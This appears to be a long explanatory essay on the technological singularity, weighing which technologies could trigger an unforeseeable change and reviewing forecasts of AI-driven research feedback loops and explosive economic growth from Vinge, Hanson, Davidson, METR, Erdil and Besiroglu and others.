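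The thesis is about what people can foresee before the change, so testing it against the industrial revolution would mean asking what people in 1700 knew about the world of 1900. Pointing to the many good forecasts made since the industrial revolution is a weaker objection, because the people who made them lived after the change began.

Companies are also an imperfect stand-in for superhuman minds, because they consist of people who need wages and sleep and may quit if unhappy. Anyone who understands people can therefore predict a good deal about companies. Minds made of software might have none of these limits, so the fact that society absorbed companies shows only that it can absorb superhuman abilities when ordinary people supply them.

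### Faster copies and automated adoption

One reply to the historical argument is that software can spread faster than machinery because people can copy it. Manufacturers had to build each electric motor and install it in a particular factory, whereas an AI company can give hundreds of millions of people a better model almost at once. Max More expected a few superhuman minds to change little and millions to change far more. If those minds are programs, going from a few to millions mainly requires enough computers. Clark said in his Oxford lecture that he expected AI that designs its own successors to bring greater change than any of his listeners had experienced.

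Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such rapid access is new. People who took up the internet in the 1990s had years to learn about it while prices fell, but people now have to decide whether to use each AI feature as soon as they hear of it. They think this makes adoption feel much faster but speeds it up only slightly, because access is only one of many steps. For example, nearly a year after "thinking" models first appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel has a similar impression. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), he found people taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". These observations concern tools that people have to learn to use, and may not apply to systems that need little human help.

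AI might also do the work of adoption. Factory owners needed decades to find a better layout, partly because people had to think of it, try it and teach it to one another. AI systems could propose new ways of working and train the staff, or run new companies that have no old habits to change.

*AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026) quotes an interview in which Narayanan said he expected AI to do any task that people can specify precisely. He expected people to keep the "interstitial" tasks between these, such as working out what to do next, because unknown dangers would make them reluctant to hand over such decisions. In his conference talk, he called a future in which AI owns and runs companies dystopian, even if the AI has good goals.

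This answer depends on what people choose to allow. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as "as much a prescription as a prediction", and a country could require human managers by law. But if companies without human managers were cheaper and faster, countries that banned them would face pressure to lift the ban. Some bottlenecks would remain whatever the law allowed. Even if AI could write a training course in minutes, it couldn't find out in a week whether a drug is safe to take for ten years.

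### Slow change that nobody foresees

Even if adoption takes decades, people may not know where it is leading. Narayanan and Kapoor say the social effects of AI three to five years ahead are "anyone's guess", even if its abilities stop improving. AI companions surprised most observers, while the election manipulation many people had predicted did not materialise. Narayanan and Kapoor consider technical progress easier to predict than its social effects, so they advise governments to build resilience, the ability to respond well to unforeseen events.

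Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that there is a limit to how far ahead people can foresee. They write that people at the start of the industrial revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. They decline to describe what comes after the period their essay covers. This limit resembles the moving horizon that Lorrey and Chislenko described in 1998.

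Slow change can also have radical results. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to become able, over the next few decades, to replace people in much of what they do. Its author argues that, if so, "normal" is the wrong word for the technology.

A change can also seem gradual to the people who develop it and sudden to others. In 1998 Sullivan mentioned isolated hunter-gatherers who meet people from an industrial society. Industry developed over generations in the countries that built it, but the hunter-gatherers might encounter it in one day. Similarly, if AI developed gradually inside a few companies that kept their best systems private, everyone else could experience its release as a single event.

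## Which technology could be the trigger

The four views disagree about whether a single event could make the future impossible to foresee, but together they suggest what such an event would have to do. They point to four conditions:

- Breadth: the technology affects most human activities.
- Feedback: it speeds up its own further development.
- Fast spread: people take it up faster than laws, companies and habits can adapt.
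- Unfamiliar minds: it puts important decisions in the hands of minds that people model poorly.

Vinge's argument depends on unfamiliar minds that affect much of human life, since minds isolated on a neutron star would leave most human forecasts intact. Repeated self-improvement strengthens his case by making each generation of minds stranger than the last, but one superhuman mind that never improved itself could still invalidate many forecasts.

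If the speed of change limits foresight, the trigger need not be a new kind of mind. It does need feedback, because foresight shrinks only while growth keeps accelerating, and the acceleration has to reach most of the economy. Fast spread matters most to people who doubt that any event changes everything at once. For example, More, Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that a superhuman mind existed in a laboratory and still expect decades of adjustment. Bostrom and others who think forecasts would survive the event would add the requirement that people not know the new minds' goals, because a capable mind with known goals is fairly predictable.

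Electricity meets the condition of breadth, because it reached almost every activity, but it meets few of the other conditions. Factory owners took 40 years to reorganise around it, so people could revise their forecasts as the change happened.

### Powerful tools without new minds

Nuclear weapons arrived far more suddenly than electricity. The United States used them in 1945 and was the only country that had them until 1949. In Hanson's 1998 discussion, Anders Sandberg used this case to examine the idea of a "dominant technology", one that gives its first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. The United States couldn't enforce worldwide control over the development of nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers later discouraged many other countries from building them, but no single country gained lasting dominance.

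Sandberg concluded from this that a dominant technology would have to be one that no other technology could stop, including simple methods such as hiding and infiltration. Its owner would need a lead large enough to prevent anyone else from developing a rival, and a way to detect such attempts. The owner would also have to be willing to use the technology even if desperate groups might strike back irrationally. Sandberg thought superintelligent AI and nanotechnology were unlikely to qualify, because competing groups would have their own research and early prototypes.

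A single dominant owner would make the future harder to foresee, because an agent without rivals doesn't have to do what competition rewards. But nuclear weapons were a poor candidate for the trigger in other ways. A bomb doesn't help anyone design a better bomb, and the people who decided whether to use it were politicians and generals, whose fears and ambitions others could understand.

Vinge thought that no tool of this kind could be the trigger. His 1993 paper described how people might end up with only a glut of technical riches, the outcome he expected without superhuman minds. Machine intelligence might be impossible, or the human brain might be up to ten billion times more powerful than the computers of the time. Engineers then could not automate the design work that better hardware required, and hardware performance would level off. Digital devices might become extremely impressive,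 but nothing would ever "wake up".

Vinge wrote that people would probably regard that period as a golden age, although it would also be the end of progress. He compared it to a future that the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted. Stent himself had said that the development of minds beyond the human level would be enough to overturn his projections.

Molecular nanotechnology is a harder case for Vinge, because it could affect nearly everything people make. In 1998 Bostrom ranked it with superintelligence as one of the two most important technologies ahead, and he expected whichever came first to lead fairly soon to the other. But he didn't think nanotechnology would cause a singularity without superintelligence. A machine that can build almost anything still needs a design, and designing a complex machine or medical instrument in atomic detail would be an enormous task. He expected progress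 to be very fast by present standards, but thought it would be several years before people made most things this way.

Bostrom's argument depends on the difference between making more of something and making it better. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses fruit flies to show how quickly living things can multiply. In warm conditions a fly goes from egg to adult in about seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. A machine that copied itself at that rate could fill a continent with factories, but copying alone would not improve its design.

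Nanotechnology might contribute to a trigger mainly by supplying hardware. Bostrom thought that with enough computing power, methods such as neural networks could produce superintelligence in perhaps as little as a few years. Neural networks have since advanced a long way on ordinary chips, and nobody has yet built the general-purpose assembler that Bostrom had in mind.

### Raising human ability

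Vinge thought intelligence amplification was probably a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI. Evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind, so adding to that mind should be easier than working out what it is and then building another. He counted every improvement in how people find and share information as a gain in intelligence. He believed that even in 1993, someone with a PhD and a good computer could probably get a perfect score on any written intelligence test.

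On such a broad definition, intelligence amplification has been happening at least since people learned to write. It has affected most activities and helped people invent better tools, but the change has been gradual, and ordinary humans have continued to make the decisions. A trigger event would need a much larger step.

Brain-computer interfaces could be the trigger if they became so intimate that, in Vinge's words, users "may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent". Present implants are far from this. They help some paralysed people move a cursor or speak through a computer, restoring abilities that most people already have. Each new user also needs an operation, so the implants are unlikely to spread fast. In the email debate with Finney and colleagues, Vinge agreed that intelligence amplification might develop slowly, but he thought it could become explosive once it happened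 and might emerge from research that had not seemed relevant.

Biological enhancement would involve a longer delay. If parents used genetic methods to have more intelligent children, those children would need about 25 years to become researchers who could improve the methods, and five rounds of improvement would take more than a century. Sandberg similarly argued that gene therapy would turn the rich into a noticeable genetic upper class only if it spread much more slowly than one generation replaces another, which he thought highly unlikely. A drug that made adults far more intelligent would avoid the delay, but nobody has developed one.

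If Damien Sullivan was right that companies are already superhuman minds, Vinge's "Metaman", the network of people and machines, is the only candidate that may already exist. But it would be a weak trigger, because companies have developed over centuries and are made of people.

AI could change such a network. Anthropic has described a future in which people still control the direction of the work, but companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Anthropic sees itself as already on this path. Such a company would be a network of people and machines in which the machines did nearly all the thinking. But as long as the people still chose its aims, outsiders could predict a good deal about it from what its owners wanted.

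Vinge told Finney and colleagues that uploads would avoid most people's arguments that a machine can't think, since the software would reproduce a brain that already does. But in the most conservative version, uploaded people would only run faster. They "would not become much greater within themselves", and even if they were immortal, they would keep the limits of the original design. Uploads therefore fit the view that speed is what limits foresight much better than they fit Vinge's own view. Like Hanson's ems, they could change the economy rapidly while their motives stayed familiar.

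Brain emulations are also a distant prospect. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram doesn't include everything a program would need to think as the brain did.

### How strong the feedback has to be

An intelligence explosion needs each improvement to pay for more than one further improvement of the same size. Suppose each improvement makes m further ones possible. One improvement leads to m more, those lead to m² more, and the total is

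1 + m + m² + m³ + …

If each improvement leads to an average of m further improvements, and m is below 1, the total including the first is 1/(1 − m). That is two improvements at m = 0.5 and ten at m = 0.9. Whenever m is below 1, the process dies out unless someone supplies another improvement from outside. If m is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

AI can help to build better AI without causing an intelligence explosion. Even if a machine did all the research, each discovery might be harder than the last. I. J. Good overlooked this when he wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause one.

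Hanson's main objection in 1998 was that an engineer improving its own intelligence would normally start with the easiest improvements, so the task would get harder as it went on. He thought people who expected an explosion were assuming that each 1% gain would be exactly as hard as the last, while the engineer would have a slightly better mind for each attempt. Under those assumptions, its intelligence would reach infinity on a finite date.

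He gave several examples. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and extra years of schooling eventually add less and less to what students can produce, even though students also learn how to learn. Factory workers improve more slowly as they gain experience. Average IQ scores rose throughout the twentieth century without accelerating. Computers made chip engineers far more capable, but this did not speed up Moore's law, because the chips became harder to design.

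Apart from the computers, these examples concern human brains, which nobody could redesign. In the email debate, John Clark asked what would happen if AI needed a billion small insights but began to find them at an astronomical rate. He added that an AI could pass on whatever it learned directly to its successors. Hanson agreed that this would speed up progress, other things being equal, but asked by how much and whether other things would be equal. He noted that computers had already become vastly faster without much effect on the general rate of progress. Hal Finney replied that computers might contribute little until their power reached some threshold.

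Alexander Chislenko doubted that hardware alone would get anyone past such a threshold. He wrote in 1998 that if people could model a small insect's intelligence and then made their computers a million times faster and larger, they would get "a lot of very fast insects". He thought better minds would need better design methods, which slow humans or slow evolutionary programs would have to find. Researchers have since found methods that work much better than he expected, and AI now helps them look for more.

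Recent tests give Hanson's objection some support. In the Anthropic test that Jack Clark cited, AI models made a training program dozens of times faster. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried a harder task. People had already made its program, which trains a small language model, 33 times faster in 82 steps, The Decoder reports. METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. At that rate, a fourfold gain would take about 2,200 hours, compared with four to eight hours in Anthropic's test.

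METR gave this heavily improved program to six AI models and let them spend up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions. METR considers its estimate of the human effort very uncertain, and the two tests used different programs, but the difference in results is what Hanson would have predicted.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent working on an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. They start from several researchers' observation that agents contribute to advanced AI research but make only the easy improvements. This seriously limits progress on any one program, but it may matter less for the field as a whole, because a new type of model or training method brings a new supply of easy gains. An explosion would require AI to find those new methods as well as make the easy improvements to them.

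### Software, chips and factories

Davidson and colleagues, who work with Forethought, divide the feedback into three loops. In each one, AI improves or multiplies something that goes into making better AI. They measure progress in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the software that uses it.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Rough chance that this loop alone would accelerate | Possible growth in effective compute |
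|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research on training methods, data and other software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Research and design in the chip industry | Many months to fit new technology into factories and print the chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work, with the help of robots | Years to build new factories | 80% | A hundred-thousandfold, using energy captured on Earth |

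Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the software work first, because it is entirely virtual and AI companies already have the data. If the software loop is too weak to accelerate alone, it could still accelerate with help from the others. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for the software and chip technology loops together, and 90% for all three. They call these estimates very rough, and the estimates leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

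Their test for acceleration is whether doubling research input more than doubles output. For software, they use an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of cognitive work, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Suppose AI does all the research, every doubling of software efficiency doubles the amount of research, and the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling of work produces r doublings of output, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

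| Return on research, r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | 98 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 4.0 years |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 2.3 years |

The estimated range includes both an explosion and a process that almost stops, so Davidson and colleagues give the software loop only an even chance. The table also suggests that people can overstate the importance of the threshold at 1. Over five doublings, returns of 1.2 and 1.0 produce similar results, although these would eventually diverge.

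The delays make the most sudden versions of the trigger event less plausible. In 1998 Yudkowsky thought the last stage of self-improvement might take a fraction of a second. Davidson and colleagues consider a transition lasting minutes, hours or days very unlikely, because new models take months to train and computing power is limited. But they think the process could eventually become extremely fast, with effective compute conceivably doubling every day or so, about a hundred times the recent pace.

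They sketch three scenarios. In the gradual one, software and chip design are not enough, and rapid progress has to wait for robots to build factories. In the bumpy one, software improves about a thousandfold very quickly and then slows, and a longer surge comes later. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months and shortens the delays in making chips. Only the rapid scenario resembles Vinge's trigger event, because an explosion that needed new mines, power stations and factories would be visible from outside for years.

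The scenarios also affect Sandberg's argument about dominance. If progress in software alone were enough, one company could get far ahead, because whoever had the most chips and the best algorithms could move fastest. If chip technology also had to improve, progress would depend on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as well. The more a trigger depended on physical industry, the more countries could slow it down or demand a share of the results.

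### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

METR (2026) complained that people use the term "recursive self-improvement" for different things. Some apply it to any feedback from AI to AI, some only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and others only to AI that improves itself with no human involved. Two people can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun and both be right by their own definitions.

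Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the term and define "self-sustaining acceleration". This is the point at which AI systems are enough to make AI progress accelerate without more human researchers, more training compute or any other growth in outside inputs. Their condition for it, published in September 2026, multiplies three numbers:

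(return on research) × (how far better AI raises research effort) × (how far better algorithms raise AI ability) > 1

They use 1 for the return on research, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI ability on an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one score, and use about 6.5 for the effect of algorithms on that score. The condition then holds if an extra point on the index makes AI research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

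They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. The sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09, so each point corresponds to a productivity gain of about 9%. The product of the three numbers is about 0.56, so each improvement in AI produces a little over half of another. By the sum given earlier, such a loop would multiply outside improvements by about 2.3, but it would depend on those improvements continuing.

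The 9% figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, and faster engineers don't speed up every part of research by the same amount. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would come to only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points.

But the calculation is also an average over many models, and the effect seems to be growing. If the first eight points added nothing to productivity and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The estimate is therefore fairly good evidence that acceleration was not self-sustaining over the whole period, but weaker evidence about the latest models.

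This result is compatible with the even odds that Davidson and colleagues give. Those odds concern what would happen after AI had taken over all software research, whereas the 9% figure describes how much AI has helped while people still do much of the work. METR calls the calibration "very loose", and two of the researchers behind it wrote there that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

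The effect of better AI on research effort can also be estimated from spending. In the model, this effect equals the share of research spending used to run AI models, multiplied by a number that compares the value of better models with the value of more copies. Older studies imply a number between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI models to reach the threshold.

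No company has published that share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A share cannot exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. In September the programmer Willison (2026) described an OpenAI chart of how much its median researcher spends on coding agents. The figure was close to zero in February, about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 a day by late August. Willison guessed that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. These figures measure how much researchers use AI and what they will pay for it, but not how much research they get from it.

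Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but The Decoder reports that human code review had become the new bottleneck. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, explains why speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If writing code takes 60% of the time and AI makes it instantaneous, the remaining 40% still takes as long as before, so the whole job becomes only 2.5 times faster.

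### Faster research on a narrow front

AI could meet the feedback condition without meeting the breadth condition. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help with the rest of the economy. Only the narrow abilities have to feed back into AI research. They think progress is most likely to accelerate where a computer can check the answer, as in software, games and mathematics, while remaining slow in messier work. People might then still forecast the next year's changes in hospitals about as well as they do now, even if they could not foresee that year's advances in mathematics.

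A narrow acceleration might also stop early. Suppose two parts of a training process each use half the computing power, and AI improves only one. Even if that part becomes a thousand times more efficient, the whole process becomes slightly less than twice as efficient, because the other part still uses as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". Some parts also have limited room to improve. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

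Computing power may be the most important bottleneck. By one estimate that they cite, OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs and 90% on experiments. A thousand tireless AI researchers would still have to share the machines on which to test their ideas. There is also evidence that many better algorithms help mainly in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula:

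ability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. This may describe a choice more than a law of nature, since companies that are always buying more chips have little reason to look for algorithms that work well without them.

AI has also improved at parts of research that need judgement. In an Anthropic comparison of decisions about what to do next in AI research, its Claude Mythos Preview model did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Results on AI research tasks are mixed. Models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but they usually fail at complex debugging.

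Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also cites a test called CORE-Bench, in which a model receives a published paper's code and data and has to reproduce its results. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. But reproducing a result requires much less originality than finding one, and the two case studies by Narayanan's team suggested that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research.

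In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Jack Clark later gave much higher odds for an AI that builds its own successor, but such a system might not triple the rate of progress. Politics could also slow development. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

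### Which candidates fit

The table judges each technology as a possible trigger, assuming that people manage to develop it.

| Candidate | Breadth | Feedback | Fast spread | Unfamiliar minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI | Yes | Possible, but probably not self-sustaining so far | Possible, since people can copy software | Likely |
| Uploads | Yes | Possible, through faster research | Possible, since people can copy software | Only if someone alters them heavily |
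| Brain-computer interfaces | Possible | Possible, but weak so far | Unlikely while they need surgery | Only in an extreme form |
| Biological enhancement | Possible | Slow, unless it works on adults | Unlikely | Unlikely at first |
| Networks of people and machines | Yes | Yes, but gradual so far | Gradual so far | Only if people stop choosing the aims |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Yes | In production, but not in design | Several years, in Bostrom's view | No |

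By Vinge's definition, superhuman AI is the only strong candidate. It could think better than humans as well as faster, and Vinge expected competition to give it control over decisions. He argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, so people would favour the more dangerous versions. It is uncertain whether they would, but the other routes to unfamiliar minds are much further away.

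If the speed of change is the criterion, uploads also qualify, and so would nanotechnology combined with AI that could design things for it to build. AI is still the closest to being a trigger, though a company would have to achieve an acceleration that was self-sustaining, broad and fast. Some people think institutions set the pace of change, and on that view none of these inventions would be a trigger on the day it appeared.

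The candidate technologies may be connected. AI that greatly speeds up research could help people scan brains, design implants or build things atom by atom, so several of the other technologies could result from it.

Vinge expected the trigger event to surprise even the researchers who caused it, and imagined one of them protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters". A self-sustaining acceleration could also begin unnoticed. The 9% estimate covers a long series of models and relies on figures that companies chose to publish, so a company might pass the threshold months before outsiders had the data to detect it.

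## How fast and how widely an economy could change

The claim that change could be too fast and widespread to anticipate is easier to test if we consider the growth rate of output, the share of economic activity that changes, and the time institutions have to respond.

World output has recently grown by about 3% a year. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) calls growth of more than 30% a year "explosive". The table shows what different growth rates would mean for a government with a four-year term.

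| Annual growth | Time for output to double | Growth in four years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 13% |
| 13% | 5.7 years | 63% |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 2.9-fold |
| Doubling every month | One month | 280-trillion-fold |

No physical economy could double every month for four years, though some forecasts include growth that fast for a shorter time. An economy growing 30% a year would almost triple in size during a government's four-year term.

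### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson has forecast rates even faster than those in the last row. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes economic history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, or "modes", each far faster than the one before. Nobody measured world output before modern times, so for early dates he relied on estimates that the economist Brad De Long had derived from population. Population was a reasonable guide to output while most people lived near subsistence.

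| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Doublings of output so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 9.2 |

Hanson's formula lets a new growth mode take over gradually, and in his fit industry was still taking over. This is why the table gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years, although the world economy was doubling only about every 15 years when he wrote.

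Farming economies grew about 250 times as fast as foraging ones, and industrial economies about 140 times as fast as farming ones. If another mode of growth brought a similar speed-up, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Institutions would have little warning. In a transition Hanson simulated, the new mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6%, which would take it from 3% to about 3.2% a year. Statisticians could easily mistake this for an ordinary good year. Within six years, the economy grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

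However, three modes give only two transitions, which is very little evidence about what a third transition would be like. Hanson also counted the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, but he accepted that brain size is not directly comparable with output.

The forecast also depends on the choice of formula. A simple sum of four exponential curves fits the same data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, but puts the next doubling time anywhere between 18 days and four years. Hanson's estimates of when the next mode would arrive range from 1963 to 2162, and three of those dates had passed before he revised the paper.

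Hanson's forecasts have also varied over time. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an email of June 1998, he expected a doubling time of between one month and four years. By December 2000, he was writing that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, he predicted that growth would become 60 to 250 times faster and that output would double in a week to a month instead of every 15 years. But dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives three months and three weeks. A range of a week to a month fits better with the 6.3-year doubling time from the earlier paper.

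To test the method, Hanson fitted both formulas to data ending in 1900 and compared their forecasts with the growth in output over the twentieth century. Output grew 37-fold by 2000. The simple sum predicted a 35-fold increase, but the formula he preferred predicted only 22-fold.

In Hanson's fit of the preferred formula, industry overtakes farming in 2020, when growth is halfway between the rates of the two modes, or about 5.5% a year. Roodman estimates that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of only 3.7% a year. The formula that predicts doubling in weeks therefore overestimated growth in the first two decades after Hanson fitted it.

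The early data are also a problem. A modeller commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity* thought the data were so bad that sophisticated mathematics might offer no more insight than verbal debate. The history still gives a reason not to treat 3% growth as a permanent ceiling, since a farmer who assumed growth could never exceed the familiar rate would eventually have been wrong.

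### Why machine workers could speed up growth

The pattern of growth modes does not identify what would cause the next one, but Hanson proposed a cause in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Factories can double the stock of physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, but extra machines are little use without workers to run them, and the number of workers grows slowly. Hanson thought the whole economy might double every month or so if factories could also produce substitutes for almost all human workers.

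Davidson uses the same idea to explain why growth sped up for thousands of years and then stopped speeding up. More output fed more people, whose ideas raised output again, until birth rates in richer countries began to fall in about 1880. If machines could do every job more cheaply than people, this loop would return, because a richer economy could build more machine workers.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, estimate how strong this loop would be. From research on the American economy, they take a figure of 0.32 for the number of doublings in technology that eventually follow from one doubling of research effort. They then add the effect of doubling everything else that the economy can produce for itself:

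- With human workers, doubling the number of machines and buildings adds about 0.3 doublings of output, since the number of workers stays the same. The total is 0.62, so the loop gradually loses strength.
- With machine workers, the economy can double its workforce as well. This could add a full doubling, for a total of 1.32. Output would then rise 2.5-fold for each doubling of what goes into it, and growth would accelerate.

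Growth keeps accelerating only if the total exceeds 1, so machine workers would need to raise the effect of doubling capital from about 0.3 to at least 0.68. They could do this even if they were far from perfect substitutes for people, but they would have to take over most kinds of work, including research.

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider an economy in which technology never improves. Growth could still exceed 30% a year if machine workers were cheap enough to build very quickly. They assume that software equivalent to a human worker would need as much computing power as a human brain, which they put at 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 2023 prices, the hardware and electricity would cost about $15,000 per worker, and explosive growth would require investing 20% of the economy's output, which many countries already do.

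This result is sensitive to the estimate of how much computing it takes to match the brain. If it takes 10¹⁶ operations per second, the economy would have to invest all of its output. But the price of computing was then halving about every 2.5 years, so it would fall tenfold in a little over eight years, which would make up the difference. The calculation leaves out the robots that physical jobs would also need.

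Erdil and Besiroglu accept that something must eventually stop explosive growth, but see no obvious limit that would stop it immediately. For instance, only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land is built up. Even if output could grow only in proportion to built-up land, it could grow about 67-fold, which would take 16 years at 30% a year. They are less sure that factories and power stations could multiply fast enough. China has sustained growth of about 10% a year, largely by catching up with richer countries, and explosive growth would have to be three times as fast.

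One estimate puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Davidson's estimate is lower, at more than 10%. He combines a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a chance of more than a third that explosive growth would follow. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a shorter version of his argument, also gives at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the economy will double only about every 50 years.

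Davidson found that specialists expected much slower growth. In the most comprehensive survey he could find, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that average growth in output per person up to 2100 would stay below 5% a year. Their average forecast was 2.1%. But the survey gave them growth figures only for the twentieth century and did not mention advanced AI, so it shows their default expectations more than their views on how advanced AI would affect growth.

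### What the remaining work does to the total

Most of the disagreement is about whether machines would take over nearly all work or leave an important part undone. By Amdahl's law, if machines make a share s of the work instantaneous, the whole job speeds up by

1 / (1 − s)

This is the total gain. How quickly it arrives depends on how long people take to put the machines to work.

| Share of work automated | Total gain | Annual growth if it takes 10 years | Annual growth if it takes 30 years |
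|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Twofold | 7% | 2% |
| 90% | Tenfold | 26% | 8% |
| 99% | A hundredfold | 58% | 17% |

Automating half of all work in ten years would change society enormously, but the economy would still grow more slowly than China's. Even automating 99% of work would not raise growth to the explosive threshold if it took 30 years. The growth rate therefore depends heavily on the institutional delays that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise.

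The formula also shows how growth could speed up sharply with little warning. Suppose machines take over one percentage point of all work each year for a century. Going from 0% to 1% adds about 1% to output, and going from 50% to 51% adds 2%. Going from 90% to 91% adds 11%, because the remaining work shrinks from 10% to 9%. Growth from this source first exceeds 30% when automation goes from 96% to 97%. People would see more than 90 years of modest growth, followed by a few years of explosive growth, even though the rate of automation never changed. A forecaster could foresee this by measuring the work still left for people, but not by extending the trend in output.

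Erdil and Besiroglu argue that 1/(1 − s) is usually too pessimistic, since people can often make up for a shortage of one thing with plenty of another. A hospital with unlimited free diagnostic scans might need less of its surgeons' time, for example. They write f for the share of tasks that machines can't cheaply do, so f = 1 − s. Their formula for the total gain is

f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number that describes how badly one task substitutes for another. The further below zero it is, the worse the substitution. If machines do 90% of tasks and ρ is −1, output rises a hundredfold instead of tenfold. Moving all the workers to the remaining tasks accounts for a factor of ten, and the abundance of everything that machines produce accounts for another ten. When tasks can't substitute for one another at all, the second factor disappears and the gain is again 1/(1 − s).

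Erdil and Besiroglu think estimates for the American economy support values of ρ between about −1.2 and −0.14. But these estimates measure how easily capital replaces labour overall, and individual tasks may be harder to do without. If ρ is −2 and people still do a quarter of tasks, output rises only eightfold. Even with the fastest possible adoption, that would allow about eight years of growth at 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that conditions like these could prevent explosive growth.

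Their formula also treats machine labour as unlimited, but they estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones present models in which AI that automates research could cause accelerating or even infinite growth under certain conditions. But they also warn that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". As farming and manufacturing became more productive, their share of the economy often fell, and people spent more of their income on services whose productivity rose slowly. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites research which found that this kind of uneven innovation has already slowed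 American productivity growth. A laboratory could face the same limit if AI produced hypotheses instantly but people still had to run the experiments.

### How much work could machines take over

People who expect explosive growth usually estimate the automated share from what a future machine could do. Hanson noted in IEEE Spectrum that about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so human time is by far the largest thing a new technology could replace. He thought even radical nanotechnology would only lower the cost of capital for manufacturing, which made up less than 10% of American output. If that cost fell to nothing, the bottleneck formula would give a gain of about 11%.

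Automating all paid work would give only a threefold gain by the same formula, because the inputs that earn the remaining third of income would limit it. The case for explosive growth therefore assumes that machines would also build more factories, power stations and machines, so that those inputs could expand too.

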